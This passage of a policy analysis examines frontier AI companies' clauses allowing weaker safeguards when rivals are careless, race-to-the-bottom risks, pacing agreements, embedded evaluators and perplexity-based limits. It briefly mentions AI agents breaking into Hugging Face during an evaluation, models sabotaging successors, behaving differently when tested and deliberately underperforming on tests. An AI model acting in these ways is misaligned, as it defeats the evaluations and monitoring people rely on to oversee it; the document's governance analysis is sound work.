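| Anthropic, October 2024 and May 2025 | A rival has passed a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards, and poses a serious risk to the world | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, and invest significantly in urging the US government to regulate |
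| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival develops or releases a model at the "High" or "Critical" level without comparable safeguards | Adjust its safeguards for that type of dangerous ability | Confirm the facts rigorously, add no meaningful risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Its model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security | Adjust its recommended security level | None in that passage |

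Under Anthropic's 2023 wording, the company would loosen its restrictions in an emergency to help stop a catastrophe, after talking to a government. The 2024 wording let it lower its safeguards if a rival's carelessness had made Anthropic's own contribution to the danger, its marginal risk, small. The rival only had to be on track to pass the threshold soon. Neither of these new conditions limited how far Anthropic could lower its safeguards. The February 2026 rewrite replaced the rules that this clause modified, but Anthropic can still argue that its marginal risk is small.

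OpenAI first included such a clause in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025. The clause has the most demanding conditions of the four, but it covers rivals that "develop or release" a dangerous model, while OpenAI's announcement mentioned only rivals that release one. The difference matters because outsiders can test a released model but may know about an unreleased one only from rumours.

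The framework also allows the same result in a less obvious way. When OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, including any public evidence of how well those companies protect them. The framework does not require OpenAI to announce anything at this step. The group could therefore accept a weaker safeguard because a rival's model had raised the baseline, and the company could treat this as an ordinary release decision rather than an adjustment it had to acknowledge. A drafter who adds conditions to a competitor clause should apply them to every other provision that refers to rivals.

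In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others across the field adopted similar ones. The company removed this broad condition in September 2025 but continued to argue that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry uses them. The remaining provision in the table concerns security, which mainly protects a model's weights from theft. The reasoning is most persuasive here, because a thief gains little by stealing a model if anyone can already download an equally capable one.

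### Thresholds that shift with the market

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have looser forms of the clause, which apply earlier, when the companies decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold. They consider what is already available when making that decision.

Meta's "uniquely enable" test is the most permissive about release because it requires the strongest causal link: a model is "critical" only if a catastrophe would not occur without it. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to the tools people already have, including open-weight models. Amazon asks whether a model gives "material uplift" beyond public research or existing tools. Amazon gives internet search as an example of an existing tool, but Williams and colleagues note that the phrase might also cover other companies' models.

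The choice of baseline can matter a lot, as in this invented example. Suppose novices complete a dangerous laboratory task 5% of the time with the tools of 2021, 30% of the time with the best available model, and 35% of the time with a company's new model. The new model adds 30 percentage points over the 2021 tools but only 5 over the best available model, which the company may consider too little to matter. If a second company then releases a model that raises the rate to 40%, it can also report an increase of 5 points.

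With this kind of wording, a company never has to announce that it has lowered a safeguard, because its model never reached the level that would have required one. Outsiders will find this harder to notice than a company openly using a competitor clause. The remedy is a fixed baseline, such as the one METR quotes from the Anthropic framework then in force, which compared what attackers could do with a model to what they could do with the online resources of 2023.

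### Which wordings still apply

OpenAI's clause still appears to be in force, although the company has been planning to replace the Preparedness Framework, which contains it. Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI did not appear to have published a new version by early December.

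Meanwhile, OpenAI kept using its old framework. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, classified the Astra model as "Critical" for cybersecurity under that framework, although OpenAI had written in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported a second such classification in November.

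OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated May 2026, has no competitor clause, but the company still uses it alongside the older framework, which has one. The newer document sets out how OpenAI meets its obligations under Californian and European rules, and it keeps the fixed 2021 baseline for biological and chemical weapons. It also commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. Using the older framework's clause would not by itself release OpenAI from that commitment, though OpenAI decides what risk is acceptable.

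The texts from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are as Williams and colleagues recorded them in October 2025, and the companies may have changed them since.

### The case for a competitor clause

The reasoning behind these clauses is sometimes sensible. Suppose a rival's model gives anyone detailed help with a cyberattack, and every criminal who wants that help knows about the model and can use it. A second developer's strict filter then stops no attacks, but it still blocks some honest questions from security researchers and uses staff and computing power that could go towards more effective safety work.

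Safeguards can be expensive. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring, which checks every token (a word or fragment of a word) that a model processes, needs about 20% more computing power. A rival that skips it can offer a cheaper product or use the savings to train its next model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts that a fixed baseline gives consistency but warns that it could put a developer at a disadvantage if others proceed with weaker safeguards.

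Strict safeguards can also make a model refuse so much that customers leave for a less careful company's model, which may protect them less.

A clause might even deter the rival. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the prospect of a race keeps both firms at the safe speed. Dogwood might similarly hesitate to release a weak filter if it expected Cedar to match it within days and win the customers back. But deterrence requires a quick and nearly certain response, and these clauses only permit a company to respond, in OpenAI's case after rigorous confirmation. The response would also mostly harm the public, which would face two weakly protected models instead of one.

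A more practical argument for having some clause is that a company without one can still rewrite its promise under pressure. A narrow clause at least settles, before that pressure arises, what the company must prove and publish. This argument supports OpenAI's wording much better than Meta's, and it fails if the company can avoid the clause's requirements by using another part of the framework.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause attracted criticism as soon as OpenAI published it. Williams and colleagues point out that the same reasoning would sound odd in aviation, where an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it reduce its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. European transport regulators use comparisons in the opposite way, requiring a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. Anthropic's current duty to match rivals' better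 safeguards resembles that requirement.

### Telling whether a rival is really less careful

A company can honestly use a competitor clause only if it concludes that the rival's model has passed the capability threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would add no meaningful risk. Williams and colleagues found that no framework explained how a company would reach any of these conclusions.

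A company can easily overestimate a rival's model. It may rely on the rival's press releases, which may be exaggerated, or on published test results that aren't comparable with its own. Even with full access, companies struggle to assess their own models, as Anthropic did before adopting its ASL-3 safeguards. In 2026, OpenAI had no monitoring running on the model that broke into Hugging Face. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

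Caution also requires a company to make opposite assumptions about its own models and a rival's. OpenAI has treated some of its own models as having passed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out, which is cautious because it leads to stronger safeguards. Making the same assumption about a rival's model may lead to weaker safeguards, so the cautious assumption for a competitor clause is that the rival's model is below the threshold until tests show otherwise.

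Judging the rival's safeguards is harder still, because many of them are invisible from outside. A tester can ask a model for dangerous help and see whether it refuses, but even if it answers, the developer may detect the misuse and close the user's account before any harm occurs, or may offer that version only to vetted customers. OpenAI lists monitoring and vetted access as ways to protect a model that doesn't refuse. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes several layers of protection, including sandboxes (isolated computer environments) that a customer would never encounter. Companies may also keep safeguards secret so that attackers can't study them.

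The likely error is therefore to underestimate the rival's safeguards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI had halted training and testing of its most capable models to work on safety, which put it at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI gave this as an example of a safety decision made without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. A company in that position would struggle to "rigorously confirm" that a rival's safeguards are weaker.

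All three conclusions must be right. If a company is 80% sure of each and the errors are independent, it has only about a 51% chance of being right about all three. At 95% each, the chance is about 86%. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a company that is losing customers has a motive to err in favor of release each time.

### When lowering a safeguard adds risk

Whether a weaker safeguard adds meaningful risk depends on how the harm occurs. Companies also have to decide what "meaningful" means, and none of the wordings gives a number.

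For deliberate misuse, the argument that the help is already available depends on what attackers know and can do. Williams and colleagues identify three conditions:

- Attackers must know that the rival's model will help them. Suppose 100 people want help with a weapon, and only 40 know about the rival's poorly protected model. If the maker of a famous chatbot then removes its own filter, it opens a route for the other 60.
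- They must be able to switch easily. An open-weight model may need expensive hardware and technical skill, while the chatbot needs only a browser.
- The two models must be no more useful together than either is alone. One may be better at planning and the other at solving technical problems, so an attacker who can use both may succeed where neither would have been enough.

Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. A company that can't show that all three hold for a particular threat shouldn't conclude that its filter is useless.

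Accidents are different because the people harmed aren't looking for a dangerous model. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice, or worsens a user's delusions, does more harm as more people use it. Suppose two developers have 10 million users each. The careless one causes 3 serious harms per million users and the careful one causes 1, for a total of 40. If the careful developer relaxes its safeguards and its rate rises to 2 per million, the total becomes 50, even though that developer is still safer than its rival.

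The careful developer might reply that relaxing its safeguards will attract users from the careless one. In this example, it would have to win over all 10 million of its rival's users just to bring the total back to 40. Its argument is stronger if strict safeguards are driving its own users away. Keeping them would cause more harm than relaxing them if more than half of its users would leave for the careless rival as a result. A company could test that claim against its customer figures before using the clause.

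Loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its operators' control, gives the least support to a competitor clause, because one risky model does not make another harmless. If one model has a 1% chance of causing such an event, a second model with the same independent chance raises the total to 1.99%, and six such models would raise it to about 5.9%. The combined chance could be lower if the models share the same flaw, since they would tend to fail in the same circumstances. It could also be higher, because escaped models might exchange code or amplify each other's behaviour.

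OpenAI's clause covers every type of dangerous ability the company tracks, including AI self-improvement, where this argument is weakest. A drafter could limit the clause to misuse, excluding accidents and loss of control.

### How one careless release can lower everyone's safeguards

When several companies have competitor clauses, one release can trigger all of them. Suppose six developers have equally capable models, and each blocks 95% of the 1,000 dangerous requests its model receives a month. One developer then cuts its safeguards and blocks only 50%. The other five could keep blocking 95%, or they could lower their rate to 55% and still be more protective than the careless developer.

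As with the fraud filters described earlier, the number of requests that get through depends on how many attackers move to the weakest model.

| Safeguards | No attackers move | Half move | All move |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six developers block 95% | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| One blocks 50%, five hold at 95% | 750 | 1,875 | 3,000 |
| One blocks 50%, five drop to 55% | 2,750 | 2,875 | 3,000 |

If every attacker moves to the careless developer, the other five are right that their stricter safeguards no longer prevent anything. If none moves, the careless developer has added 450 successful requests, and the other five add 2,000 more by relaxing their own safeguards in response. If half of the attackers move, that response still adds 1,000.

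Companies can cause this drop without coordinating, and each can say that it followed its published rules. Williams and colleagues describe it as a "race to the bottom" in which the least responsible company sets the baseline for the industry. The warning sign is that several companies adjust their safeguards soon after one release, all citing the same model. A drafter can reduce the danger by requiring each company to assess what would happen if every rival with a similar clause also used it. In the example, a company that assumes no attackers move would then have to justify an increase of 2,000 successful requests, rather than only its own share of 400.

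### How small steps add up

Safeguards can also erode through a series of small changes. Suppose a company judges that a change will increase total risk by 10%, considers this too small to matter, and goes ahead. Another company then measures its own 10% increase from the new, higher level. After ten such steps, total risk is about 2.6 times the original (1.1^10). A 1% annual chance of catastrophe would have become about 2.6%.

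Each decision can be accurate and still contribute to this erosion. Williams and colleagues call it the "boiling frog" problem, and the Frontier Model Forum has warned of "risk creep". The erosion is hard to see in any one company's announcement. Someone would have to compare the current level of safeguards with the starting level, and no company has a particular duty to do that across the industry.

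A better clause would measure every increase in risk against the level on a fixed date and limit the total increase. A limit of 50% would allow the first four steps, which together raise risk by about 46%. The fifth would bring the total increase to 61%, so the company that proposed it would have to keep its safeguards. This assumes that someone can measure total risk well enough to apply the limit. Where nobody can, the drafter should set limits on things that are easier to measure, such as the share of dangerous test requests that a model must block.

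### What staying "more protective" achieves

OpenAI's duty to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's prevents it from matching or undercutting the developer whose carelessness activated the clause. If two companies have the same duty and can see each other's safeguards accurately, neither can use the clause to drop below the other. The duty continues after OpenAI changes its safeguards, so if the careless developer improves its own, OpenAI must improve too to remain more protective.

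It doesn't limit how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards. In the example above, a company could go from blocking 95% of dangerous requests to blocking 55% and still comply. If the rival had released an open-weight model with no filter, even a very poor filter would count as more protective. The ban on adding meaningful risk is meant to prevent such a drop, but whether it does depends almost entirely on how OpenAI judges that risk.

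The duty also depends on what OpenAI believes about the rival. Suppose two developers each block 90% of dangerous requests, but each underestimates the other's rate by 10 percentage points because it can't see all of the other's safeguards. Each thinks the other blocks 80% and lowers its own rate to 85%, believing it is still 5 points ahead. Each then sees the other at 75% and drops to 80%. After four rounds both are at 70%, although neither started out careless and both tried to stay more protective than the other.

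"More protective" can also be ambiguous, because one company may have a better filter while the other vets its customers more carefully. Unless the clause specifies a common test, each can claim to be more protective by choosing the measure on which it does best. OpenAI promises to share information that validates its claim, but doesn't specify who will receive it or whether they can dispute it.

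### Writing a narrower clause

A drafter who includes a competitor clause should first decide what proof it requires. The clause should make the company test the rival's released model with the same tests it uses on its own, and assume that the rival's safeguards are adequate until evidence shows otherwise. Forecasts and reports of unreleased models shouldn't count. A high standard of proof will sometimes keep a safeguard in place after it has stopped being useful, and the company will lose sales as a result. The high standard is still justified because dropping a safeguard that is still useful could be irreversible.

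An outside assessor should then confirm all three conclusions, including the effect on total risk. The assessor shouldn't depend on the company for future work, or it will have a reason to agree. The clause should also require existing safeguards to stay in place while the assessor works. Otherwise a company could lower them immediately and argue about the evidence for months. The assessor also needs a way to learn enough about a rival's hidden safeguards. That is a separate problem, but if nobody can solve it in a given case, the company shouldn't be able to use the clause.

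Public notice should come before the change takes effect. OpenAI's clause requires the company to acknowledge an adjustment but sets no date, and the company's Frontier Governance Framework allows it to publish a material update up to 30 days after making it. In a fast race, rivals could respond to a visible change in the product before seeing the reasons for it. The notice should identify the type of risk, the safeguard and the size of the change. Details that would direct attackers to the weakest model should go only to the assessor and the relevant authorities.

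Company lawyers may object to such a notice because it records that the company recognised a danger and then weakened its protection. Williams and colleagues think this could make it harder to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable. The company also cannot always defend itself by showing that others were already causing the same danger. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each owner could say that its own precautions would have changed nothing, but some courts would hold every owner liable. This legal risk gives a company a selfish reason to want a narrow clause and good evidence before using it.

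The clause also needs a floor, a level below which safeguards may not fall whatever rivals do. The floor should be a measured result, such as blocking at least 90% of requests in a specified test, because a company that promises only "strong protections" could weaken them along with its rivals and still claim to keep its promise. Different dangers need different floors. The drafter might let safeguards weaken somewhat for routine cyberattacks, but not at all for help with biological weapons or for controls on the models' own behaviour. If the company sets the floor far below its current practice, the floor will do little to constrain it until its safeguards have already weakened badly.

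An adjustment should expire after a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, unless the company proves its case again. Otherwise, a temporary response to one rival's model can become permanent, especially once customers rely on the product with weaker safeguards. To keep renewal from becoming a formality, the company should have to repeat the tests on the models available at that time and get the assessor's approval.

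The duty to restore safeguards needs the most careful wording. Suppose Dogwood's weak filter leads Cedar and Alder to lower their safeguards, and Dogwood then repairs its filter. Under an ordinary competitor clause, Cedar could refuse to restore its safeguards because Alder's are still low, and Alder could refuse because Cedar's are, even though the original reason is gone. The drafter can prevent this by stating that a rival's low safeguards are no excuse if the rival lowered them under such a clause. Once Dogwood repaired its filter, Cedar and Alder would both have to restore their safeguards by a set date, without waiting for each other.

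## Checking what rivals are building before they release it

Developers use their most capable models internally before anyone outside can test them. A company that has promised to slow down could keep its public models within the agreed limit while developing a stronger one in private. Its rivals would keep holding back until the stronger model came out, and by then they would be behind.

Outsiders who see only a developer's public models can miss a change in its pace of progress, even when nobody intends to deceive them. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. On Anthropic's own index of test results, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding period, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la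 IA* (2026). Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better AI systems) that someone who saw only the public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump.

Anthropic broke no agreement, because none limited its speed. But a company that had signed one could have looked compliant for months.

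### What a company gains before its rivals notice

In the version of Fudenberg and Koh's model described earlier, each firm sees any change in its rival's speed immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then add a deployment lag, L. A firm's new capability earns profits, adds to the risk and becomes visible to the rival only after L units of time.

Suppose both firms are advancing at the speed of safety progress, g, measured as a fraction of full speed, and one secretly switches to full speed. The rival notices after L units of time and switches too, but since neither can exceed full speed, it never catches up, and the firm that broke the agreement keeps a lead of L(1 − g). If safety advances at half of full speed, each month of secrecy adds half a month to that permanent lead.

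The effect of the detection lag, L, depends on the size of the hazard. Below the lower cutoff, both firms would earn more by racing, so no lag is short enough to sustain pacing. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag. Between the cutoffs, pacing can hold only if L is no longer than a maximum, L*. Racing also remains an equilibrium however short the lag is, so quick detection makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it.

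### Calculating the longest tolerable lag

The earlier worked example had α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2, which made pacing worth 0.4. For simplicity, let the hazard be a constant λ whenever the leading firm's public capability is above the safety threshold.

Fudenberg and Koh write B(L) for the value of breaking the agreement (B here is a payoff, not the rival's capability). While the rival is still pacing, the cheating firm's profit grows at 2 from its own progress and shrinks at 1/2 from the rival's, a net 1.5. Subtracting the discount rate of 3 and the hazard λ, the value of each later moment falls at rate 1.5 + λ. Once both race, profit grows at only 1, so the value falls at rate 2 + λ. Adding up the two periods gives:

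B(L) = [1 − exp(−(1.5 + λ)L)] / (1.5 + λ) + exp(−(1.5 + λ)L) / (2 + λ)

The longest tolerable lag is the one at which cheating is worth exactly as much as pacing. Setting B(L*) to 0.4 and rearranging gives:

exp(−(1.5 + λ)L*) = 0.8(1 − λ)(2 + λ)

With λ at 0.8, the right-hand side is 0.8 × 0.2 × 2.8 = 0.448. Its natural logarithm is −0.803, and dividing by −2.3 gives an L* of about 0.35.

| Hazard λ | Value of cheating if the rival saw it at once | Value of cheating if the rival never saw it | Longest tolerable lag L* | Lead gained at that lag |
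|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.476 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.435 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 1.0 | 0.333 | 0.400 | Any | No limit |

At a hazard of 1, even a firm that could race forever without being detected would get only 0.4, the same as from pacing, so the danger alone is enough to deter it.

The time unit is arbitrary, so the real length of an L* of 0.35 depends on how fast a company discounts future profits. The discount rate is 3 per unit. If a company discounts profits at 25% a month, one unit is a year and the tolerable lag is about four months. At 30% a year, one unit is ten years and the lag is three and a half years.

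Comparing the rows is more useful to a drafter. A firm that puts the hazard at 0.6 tolerates a lag only about a seventh as long as a firm that puts it at 0.9 does. The firm least worried about the danger therefore determines how quickly the others must be able to detect a breach.

The model probably understates the problem in two ways. It treats hidden AI models as harmless, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, before any public release of the models involved. It also gives both firms the same top speed. If a company's hidden AI models helped it develop at twice that speed, the lead from a lag of L would be 1.5L instead of 0.5L.

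### What reports and mutual tests reveal

The easiest remedy is for each company to disclose its unreleased models. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover some internal models, but they come out only every three to six months. If reports are six months apart and each is published a month after its cut-off date, a lead that began just after one cut-off could stay hidden for seven months, longer than the time that usually separates the leading American companies.

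The company also writes the report itself. METR checked part of Anthropic's August report against a private version and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold already. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it concerned, so even an outside review that corrects a company's judgement can come too late for a rival to act on.

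Rivals can also test each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results. Such tests help with the problem in the previous section, because a company can see how a rival's model behaves without its outer filters. The 2025 tests did little about deployment lag, because the models were already publicly available. Testing unreleased models would reduce the lag, but it would also show each company its competitor's next product.

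The Frontier Model Forum offers a less intrusive channel. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement can spread a warning quickly when the company that discovers a problem wants others to know, but a company hiding a lead will not report it.

METR's pilot report, published on 19 May 2026, came closer to what a pacing agreement needs. It assessed the risk from AI agents that developers were running internally in February and March. Fudenberg and Koh cite it as evidence of the gap between internal and public capabilities. But events from early February were more than three months old by the time the report appeared.

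Testing a model shortly before its release doesn't close the gap either. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can do damage while its developer is still using it internally, for instance by sabotaging its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use, and a tester who sees only the finished model can't examine them. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it has been working towards becoming an embedded evaluator, but its argument about timing is still sound.

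### The evaluators now inside Anthropic

An evaluator embedded in a company can observe a model during development instead of waiting for the company to announce it. Fudenberg and Koh name METR as the kind of organisation that could shorten or remove the lag this way.

Anthropic has appointed several evaluators since September 2026 and given them very different rights. It announced the first, the consulting company Accenture, on 18 September in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). It added METR and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, gives the terms.

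| Evaluator | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Six staff with company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Needs no approval; Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| SecureBio | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
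| Faculty, Accenture's AI business | Early stage; planned work includes model evaluations and safeguard tests | More limited than METR's |
| Hugging Face | In early discussions | Nothing announced |

Anthropic has also defined a middle tier, whose members would receive more information than SecureBio and could publish without approval. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR is the only evaluator with employee-like access, and OpenAI had only promised a similar arrangement when the article was published.

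That leaves the checking one-sided, because METR's presence can reassure OpenAI and Google about Anthropic but gives Anthropic no information about them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing fails if either firm can hide a large enough lead, so an agreement needs evaluators inside every member whose defection could undo it.

Six people are also very few for a company of Anthropic's size. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. He argues that six people reading internal reviews, training records and incident reports will leave a lot unread. This objection is strong if METR is supposed to certify that Anthropic is safe, but weaker if evaluators only need to find out whether the company has built something above an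 agreed limit. They could begin by comparing a company's total computing power with the amount its declared projects use. If those projects account for only 85% of it, the evaluators should ask about the rest.

The evaluators would also need to speak to staff without managers present. METR asked developers to allow private interviews and timely publication, and to disclose any limits on access. The agreement itself should include these terms, because a company that starts hiding a lead will have good reason to restrict the evaluators' access. Refusing an interview or suddenly closing off a system should then count as a warning in itself.

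### What evaluators can tell the world

Anthropic says it can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are meant to see this evidence and publish their conclusions. METR's November assessment is the best test of this arrangement so far.

METR's team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and say that the redactions affected them. According to Infobae, METR admitted that readers must therefore trust its judgement more than is ideal.

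These redactions don't show how the new arrangement will work, because the assessment was separate from the embedded evaluators, according to a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The embedded team's terms allow only narrow redactions, but METR has not yet tested them with a finding that Anthropic badly wants to keep private.

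McCandlish defended the redactions partly on safety grounds. He wrote that explaining what had caused the acceleration "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster." He has a point, because an evaluator who revealed a more efficient training method would help every rival speed up, which a pacing agreement is meant to prevent. But the argument also suits a company protecting trade secrets, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed.

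To respond to a breach, rivals need to know that a company has exceeded the limit and by how much, but they don't need the method. An agreement could have the evaluator report a few fixed figures to all members within days, and leave the full report and the arguments over redactions until later. In the worked example with a hazard of 0.8, cutting the lag from 0.5 to 0.2 would allow an otherwise unsustainable agreement to hold, even if rivals learned nothing else.

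A rival that starts racing as soon as it sees an uncertain figure may punish a company that has complied with the agreement. METR's central estimate for Anthropic was about twice the old rate, but METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. If an agreement had capped members at 1.5 times their old rate, nobody could have said with confidence that Anthropic had broken it. A preliminary figure should therefore prompt an urgent inspection, and the agreement should allow retaliation only after the inspectors confirm the figure.

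Giving outside evaluators company laptops creates a security risk, because each evaluator is another person a spy could bribe or hack. Anthropic keeps customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models off limits. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic withholds the designs because evaluators may also work for rivals, and that METR separates its embedded team from its other staff. This separation protects secrets but makes it harder for METR to compare companies. Common tests, with results in the same form from every company, would let METR make the comparison without moving secrets between teams.

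### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Anthropic's standard is that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on that company. METR seems to meet this fairly well. It took no payment for the November assessment, though it received free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's findings were also awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just asked the industry to slow down.

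Accenture's position is more doubtful because it earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, which gives it reasons to stay on good terms with the companies that supply the models. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that there is still no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report.

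Even a careful evaluator needs an invitation from the company it evaluates. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and Anthropic became more flexible only as the talks went on. A company that chooses its evaluator can also decline to rehire it after a damaging report. Members could prevent this by paying into a common fund and letting a separate body assign evaluators for fixed terms that no single company can end.

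### Which quantity a shared limit should use

Evaluators can't report a breach until the members agree on what to measure. Each obvious measure would let members race without exceeding the limit.

| Measure | Main attraction | How a developer could comply and still race |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used for training | Evaluators can check it against hardware and electricity | Find methods that get more from the same computing power |
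| Scores on capability tests | They concern abilities people care about | Avoid the tested skills, or hold back effort during the test |
| Speed of improvement | It limits what a pacing agreement is meant to limit | Dispute the starting rate, or choose a favourable period |
| Perplexity | It tracks the basic model before anyone adapts it to particular tasks | Improve the model after pretraining |

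METR's assessment weakens the case for relying on computing power alone. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused Anthropic's acceleration, and guessed that using AI in research accounted for about 80% of it. A limit on computing power might not have prevented most of that acceleration.

Test scores can also mislead. METR warned that Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement. A cap on scores would also give companies a reason to make their models score badly, so evaluators would have to run the tests themselves and look for signs that a model was deliberately underperforming.

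Speed of progress is the most natural measure for pacing, but small differences in method can change the conclusion. Anthropic's framework counts two years of progress in one year as one sign of a highly capable model. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, read the November assessment as showing that this had probably happened. But the 95% confidence interval on Anthropic's index ran from 1.5 to 2.8, which includes the threshold of 2.

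### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different measure on 22 November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity. OpenAI adopted the idea in its policy statement of 30 November, for use alongside other evaluations.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. For each token, the tester takes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. The average of these numbers is the log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, and lower is better. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a log-perplexity of about 0.69.

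The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* give the scores OpenAI published. The middle column assumes natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Equivalent constant chance given to the correct token | What OpenAI associates with that level |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
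| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | New abilities that OpenAI can't yet identify |

The last row shows why Pachocki wants a general measure. A test for dangerous biology can't detect an ability nobody thought to test for, but a falling perplexity score might be an early sign of one. He proposes that developers commit not to cross a common limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning. In a later statement, OpenAI similarly said that the conditions for passing the first threshold should focus on how well people can monitor the models.

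Mint's *Explained* also quotes Pachocki's list of the measure's weaknesses. Developers train and test on different data, so their scores aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's own scores come from its internal code, which rivals don't have. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits 1,000 characters into 250 tokens and scores 0.80 per token, for a total of 200. Another splits them into 200 tokens and scores 0.95 per token, for a total of 190. The second looks worse per token, but its lower total means it predicts the text better. Dividing the total by the number of characters would solve this. To address the difference in data, an evaluator could test every model on the same secret texts, which no company had trained on.

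A harder problem is that perplexity covers only pretraining. Developers then train models to reason at length, which greatly improves their abilities without lowering perplexity. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although GPT-5.2 came out more than two years later and is far more capable. A company could stop just short of a perplexity limit and put all its effort into later training. It would comply while the danger grew, much as Gan's laboratories did when a rule covered safety spending but not speed.

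Perplexity also doesn't correspond to any particular task, so a drafter can't tell from a score whether a model will help to make a weapon. And nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some of the text is inherently unpredictable. A model that improves from 0.8 to 0.7 has closed half the gap if the lowest possible score is 0.6, but only a third if it is 0.5. Pachocki expects small improvements near the lowest possible score to bring larger jumps in intelligence, so a limit set there would need much finer measurement.

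Microsoft's AI chief and researchers at Google DeepMind have also raised objections, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. The article adds that Pachocki set no first limit or date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites Reuters' finding that the plan doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

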